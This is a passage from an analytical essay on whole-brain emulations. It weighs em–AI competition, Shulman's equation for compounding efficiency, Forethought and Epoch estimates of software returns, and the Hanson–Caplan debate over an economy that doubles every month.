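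Many ems might refuse to merge anyway. A merger would expose each em's secrets, including those other people had entrusted to it. Sotala and Valpola warn that an enemy could send in a mind with planted flaws. Two ems might also discover only after merging that their goals differed, and a court would have to decide whether their old contracts still applied.

### When the other software is AI

The most powerful program an em could connect to would be an AI. Hanson assumed that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability, which would leave a long period of high demand for em workers. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, a century of research would cover 25 to 50% of the distance.

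Progress has been much faster than that. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics, and as of late 2026, AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

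"Halfway to human ability" is hard to measure, but AI is clearly well past it in mathematics and programming, and the first human em is probably still decades away. Hanson's assumption could still hold only if governments reversed much of this progress, for instance by banning advanced AI while brain research continued. Otherwise the first ems will compete with AI. An employer won't pay an em more than the price of an AI that does the same job, so the large em workforce that Hanson describes might never form.

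### Would an em add anything to the AI?

An em with a strong AI could do far more than an em alone, but it is less clear whether it could do more than the AI alone. Any advantage from the partnership may be temporary, as it largely was in chess. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that human help rarely improves their play.

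In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, perhaps because people overruled it at the wrong times. The experiments tested ordinary people using older systems, but an em would presumably make similar mistakes.

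Cost makes the comparison worse for ems. A current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. If an em running at five times human speed took four subjective hours to write it, the memo would cost $32,000 at the central price of $40,000 per clock hour. If the AI wrote the memo and the em spent ten subjective minutes checking it, the checking alone would cost about $1,300. The 20,000 H100s that ran the em could instead run 1,250 copies of an AI model that needs 16 chips.

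The best reply is that an em offers a particular person's judgement or values, which are distinct from general ability. An AI might predict what a company's founder would decide, but the founder might trust only her own mind to make the decision. The same could apply to a scientist whose sense of which problems are worth working on nobody has managed to put into words.

This is a reasonable but narrow argument for having some ems. While the founder is alive, she can make the decision herself for far less than $40,000 an hour. Her em would help mainly when there were too many decisions for her to make, or they came too fast, for example if thousands of AI agents needed her approval. The em would also have to still share her judgement after years of running, and slightly wrong update rules might prevent that.

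The more deeply an em connects to other software, the less clear it is who is making the decisions. If the em reads an AI's advice on a screen, it is fairly clear who decides. If an AI module supplies its memories, suggests its plans and shapes what it notices, the decision may owe little to the original person. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either by replacing the brain part by part or by uploading and then enhancing the result. Someone who took that route as far as possible might end up with a very able mind, but it would be hard to tell how much of its ability came from the person.

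### Brain data could improve AI first

Research on uploading might help AI get ahead of ems. Researchers will have to record and map many smaller pieces of brain tissue before they can run a whole human brain, and they will have that data years or decades before the first em. AI developers could use it to train networks to imitate the activity of real neurons and so pick up some of the brain's knowledge of the world. They wouldn't need a complete brain or a particular person's memories.

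In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues tried a small version of this by training an image-recognition network to represent pictures more as a mouse's visual cortex does. The network became modestly better at handling noisy or deliberately misleading images.

Brain wiring may also be of limited use to AI, because it evolved to suit the behaviour of living neurons and might work badly with the much simpler units in an artificial network. Data on neural activity avoids part of this problem, since a network can learn to reproduce the activity without copying the wiring.

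The argument may matter less now. AI has reached its present level with very little data from brain scans, and it could pass human ability in most fields before anyone finishes mapping a mouse's brain. In that case, brain data would come too late to give AI its lead, and AI would be more likely to speed up the development of the first em.

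## Would each improvement speed up the next?

When ems become cheaper to run, their owners can run more of them on the same computers and have some look for the next saving. Each saving arrives sooner than the last if the workforce grows faster than savings get harder to find, and progress slows if it grows more slowly. Shulman gave a simple equation for this relationship in November 2008, in one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected.

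### Shulman's equation

The stock of research, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people or ems have spent on improving emulation. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore employs *h* × *e* researchers, and *s* grows by that many researcher-years every year:

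growth of *s* per year = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Efficiency depends on *s* because past research lets the same hardware run more ems. Shulman did not specify how efficiency changes with *s*. A simple assumption is that *e* is proportional to *s*ᵖ, where *p* is a fixed number. Doubling the stock of research then multiplies efficiency by 2ᵖ, or doubles it *p* times, so *p* is the returns to research. If *p* is 0.5, twice as much research lets the same hardware run 1.41 times as many ems. If *p* is 1, it can run twice as many, and if *p* is 2, four times as many.

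Each doubling of *s* takes twice as much research as the one before, but the project has 2ᵖ times as many ems to do it, so the doubling takes 2 ÷ 2ᵖ = 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the last. When *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though progress never stops. When *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *p* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

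Solving the equation with fixed hardware gives the same three cases. For any *p* other than 1,

*s*¹⁻ᵖ = *s*₀¹⁻ᵖ + (1 − *p*) × *k* × *h* × *t*

where *s*₀ is the stock of research at the start, *k* is the constant that links *e* to *s*ᵖ, and *t* is the time in years. If *p* is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily without limit. If *p* is above 1, it falls and reaches zero on a definite date, when *s* would have to be infinite. No real project gets that far, so the result means only that something outside the equation has to stop the growth first.

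Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need efficiency to be "a very specific function" of the research so far, and a different function for each amount of hardware. He thought improvement would slow to a crawl if efficiency were lower than that, and explode with ten times the hardware. This is right if the doubling time is fixed in advance. Otherwise, *p* = 1 gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware. Ten times as much hardware makes each doubling take a tenth of the time, but growth stays exponential. Steady growth also requires a less exact function than Shulman suggests. If *p* were 0.9, each doubling would take only 7% longer than the one before, and the pace would halve after ten doublings.

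### How much depends on the first workforce

Suppose that a project has 10,000 researcher-years behind it, about what 1,000 people do in ten years, and enough hardware to run 1,000 em researchers at human speed. With *p* = 1, the stock of research doubles in 10 × 0.693 = 6.9 years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For other values of *p*, the first doubling takes

10 × (2¹⁻ᵖ − 1) ÷ (1 − *p*) years.

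This comes to 8.3 years if *p* is 0.5 and 5 years if *p* is 2. With enough hardware for a million em researchers, each of these times is 1,000 times shorter.

| Returns to research (*p*) | First doubling of *s*: 1,000 ems | First doubling of *s*: a million ems | Thousandfold gain in efficiency: 1,000 ems | Thousandfold gain in efficiency: a million ems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 3.0 days | 20,000 years | 20 years |
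| 1 | 6.9 years | 2.5 days | 69 years | 25 days |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.8 days | 9.7 years | 3.5 days |

The size of the workforce matters far more than *p* at first, but both matter greatly over a thousandfold gain. Even if two people agree about everything else, one who expects 1,000 em researchers and a *p* of 0.5 will find Shulman's talk of an explosion absurd, while one who expects a million researchers and a *p* of 1 will find it obvious.

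Shulman's scenario starts when an em engineer is already cheaper than a human one. A government can then hand over a large share of the country's server farms, which he thinks would be enough to run many millions of ems. The first working ems would be far fewer. All the AI chips that might exist by the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 ems, which at five times human speed would do the work of 25,000 researchers.

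The starting stock of research also matters, because the times in the table depend on the ratio of past research to present researchers. Most of the work behind the first em will probably have gone into scanning brains and modelling neurons. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years went into making ems cheaper, every time in the table would be a tenth as long.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut the price of an em from $40,000 an hour to $40 without making the em any cleverer. Shulman counts the "effective" number of researchers, so an em that did the work of two would count as two, but someone would first have to find a way to make such an em. If nobody can usefully edit an em's brain, compounding improvements would only produce many cheap ems of the same ability.

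### What the equation leaves out

A million researchers make progress less than 1,000 times as fast as 1,000 researchers do, because many of them will have the same idea or repeat each other's failures. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.6. A million researchers would then make progress 63 times as fast as 1,000. Hanson thinks the power is closer to 0.5, which would make progress 32 times as fast. At *p* = 1, the first doubling with a million ems would take 40 days on Forethought's assumption and 80 days on Hanson's, instead of two and a half days.

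Some work also has to happen in order. In two and a half days, a million ems at human speed would do thousands of researcher-years of work, but each would have worked for only two and a half days. They couldn't find out in that time whether a more efficient version of an em stays sane for a year. If each doubling of efficiency needed a trial lasting one subjective year, ten doublings would take at least two calendar years at five times human speed, whatever the size of the workforce. Owners could run shorter trials and accept the risk.

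Running ems faster helps with this problem, but running more of them doesn't. Under Forethought's central assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Since an em on today's chips can't run at much more than five times human speed, extra hardware would mostly increase the number of ems.

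Experiments also need computers, so an em project has to divide its hardware between the ems who think of improvements and the altered ems on which they test them. Forethought gives researchers and computing power equal weight in its model of AI progress. If a project had 1,000 times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments, it would make progress only about 8 times as fast. At *p* = 1, the first doubling would then take more than ten months.

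Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give several reasons why AI researchers might get round such a shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones, and a laboratory with plenty of researchers can plan every experiment carefully and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. The first reason applies especially well to ems. An experiment on efficiency mostly consists of running a modified em, so the computing power it needs falls exactly as fast as the computing power needed to run an em, though it still takes the same subjective time.

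Research that needs living neurons or new chips would still have to wait for them, however many ems took part.

Efficiency must also have a limit, because running a human mind takes some minimum amount of computation. Forethought assumes that returns fall by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the limit. Distillation, if it worked, might cut the number of chips an em needs from 20,000 to 15, which is about ten doublings. If that were the limit and *p* started at 2, it would drop to 1 after five doublings. The runaway phase would end there, with each em needing 1/32 as many chips as at the start, and the next five doublings would come more and more slowly.

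The ceiling for AI may be much higher. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of training AI could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion once AI can do all AI research. Its reasons include the limits under which brains evolved, such as having only a few decades to learn and synapses that can adjust only to what happens near them. Those reasons don't apply much to an em, because it has to work as the original brain did. Its owners can't simply replace its way of learning with a better one.

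According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought further progress would probably become easier once human-level emulations existed, because the work would shift from scanning, which needs expensive equipment, to changing software. There would also be new ways of organising the ems. He expected diminishing returns to set in later, and thought restrictive regulation might also make progress harder. In Shulman's terms, *p* would start high and then fall. That seems more realistic than a constant *p*, but it leaves open how many doublings would come before the fall, and a takeoff depends on that number.

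### Easy gains and small gains

In the post that prompted Shulman's, Hanson forecast easy savings followed by harder ones, which fits this pattern. He added that a few key insights would help a lot, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements.

Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood the potential uses of computers long before almost anyone else, and set out to improve themselves with their own inventions. But they never became radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders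 and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's list of what gives one competitor an advantage left out an important factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better word processor saves a programmer some time, but the programmer still has to do the thinking. An em is itself a researcher, so a project that halves the cost of ems can double its research staff.

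Hanson's point about small insights is weaker against ems than it was against Engelbart's team. If improvement takes thousands of small discoveries, a small team is at a disadvantage, but a project with a million ems has a large community of its own. The work of finding small discoveries is also easy to divide, so there would be less duplicated effort than in a search for one brilliant idea. The ems would slow down if the discoveries kept getting harder, and we can't work out how fast that happens from the number of small insights in past inventions.

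### What a head start is worth

The equation also shows how far ahead a project could get. Suppose a project has a year before anyone else has a working em. With 1,000 em researchers, its ems would become 5% more efficient over the year if *p* is 0.5, and 23% more efficient if *p* is 2. Neither gain would be enough to take over the world. With a million ems and a *p* of 0.5, its ems would become 51 times as efficient, even though *p* is below 1 and progress keeps slowing. So a project that starts with enough hardware can gain a decisive lead without a runaway.

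Hanson doubted that one project could have so large an advantage. He argued that being good at making ems brings in money, but everyone else with money can also invest in research. Miller added that a rival that expected long-run profits could borrow what it needed. Shulman replied that the leader can get more expert work for its money because it can rent computers and run its own ems on them, while its rivals have to find and train people.

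Yudkowsky argued that the project gets its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage compounds. Hanson thought this was an elementary mistake. If an em engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $100 an hour for its work, a project that keeps the em for its own research gives up $100 of income, so in effect it pays the same as its rivals. Hanson said that if buying from yourself were such a good deal, firms would form large cooperatives to do it, but in practice conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

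Hanson is right if the project can sell as many hours as it likes at $100. With a million em engineers it probably couldn't, because so many would drive the price down, and Hanson expected that regulators and customers might take months or years to accept ems. During that time, the real cost of using the millionth em for research would be close to the $50 that its hardware costs. The snowball therefore depends on the leader having far more ems than it can find paying work for, which again depends on how much hardware it controls.

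Shulman suggested how a private firm might get that hardware without attracting attention. Its ems could write music, books and computer games for the firm to sell online without saying who had made them. The firm could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and offer them a share of the proceeds. This might work for an em that needs 20 chips, but it would not work for one that needs 20,000, because the firm would have to be one of the world's largest buyers of computers before it had anything to sell.

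A project's lead also lasts only as long as it can keep its methods secret. Hanson thinks the greatest leads in history, such as that of humans over other animals, arose because the others could not copy the winners. Early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because people could see what they were doing. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Shulman replies that secrecy depends heavily on loyalty. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union learned their secrets, but the project was better at keeping them from Nazi Germany. An em project could test its workers' loyalty thoroughly and regularly return them to an earlier saved state. Hanson points out that even twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions.

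Neither argument settles how long a secret would last. But the leader doesn't have to keep one for long if its ems become 51 times as efficient in a year. If a leak came after three months, its ems would already be 13 times as efficient as when it started, and rivals would be copying an old version unless the leaks were continuous.

### Evidence from AI research

Nobody can measure *p* for ems, because there are none. AI is the closest case, since it is also software that might do research on itself. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while hardware stayed the same. Their central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time the total research on it doubles. If doubling software means the same hardware can run twice as many copies, *r* is the same as *p*.

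The worked examples agree. With an *r* of 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the last, and with an *r* of 3, each takes 63% as long. Shulman's equation gives the same figures for doublings of efficiency, which take 2^(1/*p* − 1) times as long as the one before. (This differs from the factor for doublings of *s*, because efficiency and the stock of research double at different rates.)

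To estimate *r*, researchers at Epoch AI compared how fast programs had improved with how fast the number of people working on them had grown. They estimated 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits), 1.6 for reducing the data AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Most of these are above 1, but the number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort.

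Forethought starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI further after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Past researchers could invent algorithms for ever larger machines | 1.7 |
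| Returns will fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would speed up at first. Several of the adjustments are as large as the difference between steady growth and runaway growth, and Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Forethought uses it to estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

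The 1.2 figure counts improvements in ability as extra copies. For efficiency alone, Forethought gives a range of about 1 to 2, which more closely matches the cost of running an em. But that range leaves out the deductions for computing power and for larger machines. If those two deductions applied in the same proportion, the range would fall to between 0.4 and 0.8, and progress in efficiency would slow down rather than accelerate.

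*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of AI improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. The returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far, also depend on how fast that total has grown. If it doubled every year, the returns would be 2.6, and if it doubled every six months, they would be 1.3. Some of the gains may also be due to the far greater computing power companies bought during those years.

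For each improvement to speed up the next, AI must also be able to do the research without people. Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025 that the best AI systems could outdo human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, although people did better when they had more time. AI can now do much longer programming tasks, but research also involves choosing questions and designing experiments.

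### Why ems might be different

An uploaded mind would be able to work on improving itself from its first day. An accurate upload of someone who invents training methods could go on inventing them, so there would be no long period in which machines could do only part of that work.

In other ways, AI progress is probably too hopeful a guide to how fast ems could improve. AI developers can discard last year's model and train any new one that works better, but the builders of an em have to keep a particular person's memories, character and ability to learn. This rules out many of the changes that made AI more efficient. The largest upward adjustment in Forethought's estimate, a factor of two, comes from making AI more capable. Doing the same for ems would require useful brain edits, which Hanson doubts anyone will find.

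The first ems might improve unusually fast, however, if Hanson is right that they will contain many unnecessary details. Few people would have worked on removing those details, whereas AI has already had many years of such work. That would be a reason to expect good returns for the first few doublings, but less so for later ones.

AI also has a delay that ems don't, since each new generation needs to be trained. Forethought allowed for this by assuming that AI developers would use some of their gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed. More efficient programs finish training sooner, but the builders of ems could not shorten a sanity trial in the same way, because a trial meant to cover a subjective year would still have to run for the whole subjective year.

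### An economy that doubles every month

Shulman's equation treats hardware as fixed, which is reasonable for a few weeks or months. Over longer periods, factories would make more computers, and Hanson expects them to do so very quickly.

Hanson describes the same two opposing effects. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes from IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he says that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas. He bases his forecast on the last two great changes, to farming and to industry, rather than on a calculation of which effect would be stronger. He assumes that the next change would raise growth by a similar factor, between 60 and 250. The world economy, which doubled about every 15 years, would then double "in somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives between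 three weeks and three months, so his estimate is a little faster than his method implies.

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* uses the same reasoning to estimate that the economy would be doubling every month or faster within five years of the start of the change. The evidence is thin because so few such changes have occurred. Hanson counts five, but only by including the growth of genomes over billions of years.

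The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, rejects the forecast. He wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, and that something as simple as zoning rules could prevent it. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that obstacles had delayed those changes without preventing them. He also asked whether everyone would keep their obstacles if removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since larger and faster changes run into more of them. Even if ems arrived, he thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling would be a generous estimate.

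One in a million is far too confident, given that growth has jumped by large factors before. But Caplan is right that past jumps don't show how to build a power station in a month. Yudkowsky said in a comment on Econlib that, to be that confident, Caplan would have to know that molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) is impossible. Nobody has built such machines, so this is a reason to think monthly doubling might be possible eventually, but not much of a reason to expect it in the first years of an em economy.

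Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tries to estimate directly how fast factories could multiply. American manufacturers take about two years to produce goods worth as much as their buildings and machines. With robots doing the physical work and AI managing them well, Forethought thinks the stock of robots and factories could at first double in about a year. Production then gets cheaper with experience. In other industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled a few times, so Forethought expects growth to become twice as fast after every one to five doublings. It estimates the limit by looking at animals, which also build copies of themselves. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

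If factories started by doubling in number once a year, and growth became twice as fast after every three doublings, they would be doubling in less than a month after about five and a half years, when there would be 4,096 times as many of them. Reaching that speed would take less than two years if growth became twice as fast after every doubling, and more than nine years and a millionfold expansion if that happened only after every five. On these figures, Caplan is probably wrong that yearly doubling is impossible, but Hanson's monthly doubling would come only after a huge expansion. Ems could do the work that Forethought assigns to AI, though they would need robots too.

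More hardware can make up for poor returns to research. In Shulman's equation, a project with 1,000 em researchers, fixed hardware and a *p* of 0.5 needs 20,000 years to make ems 1,000 times as efficient. Doubling the hardware every year would cut this to about 14 years, and doubling it every month would cut it to about 17 months. In those 17 months the hardware would grow more than 100,000-fold, so factories would add far more ems than research would.
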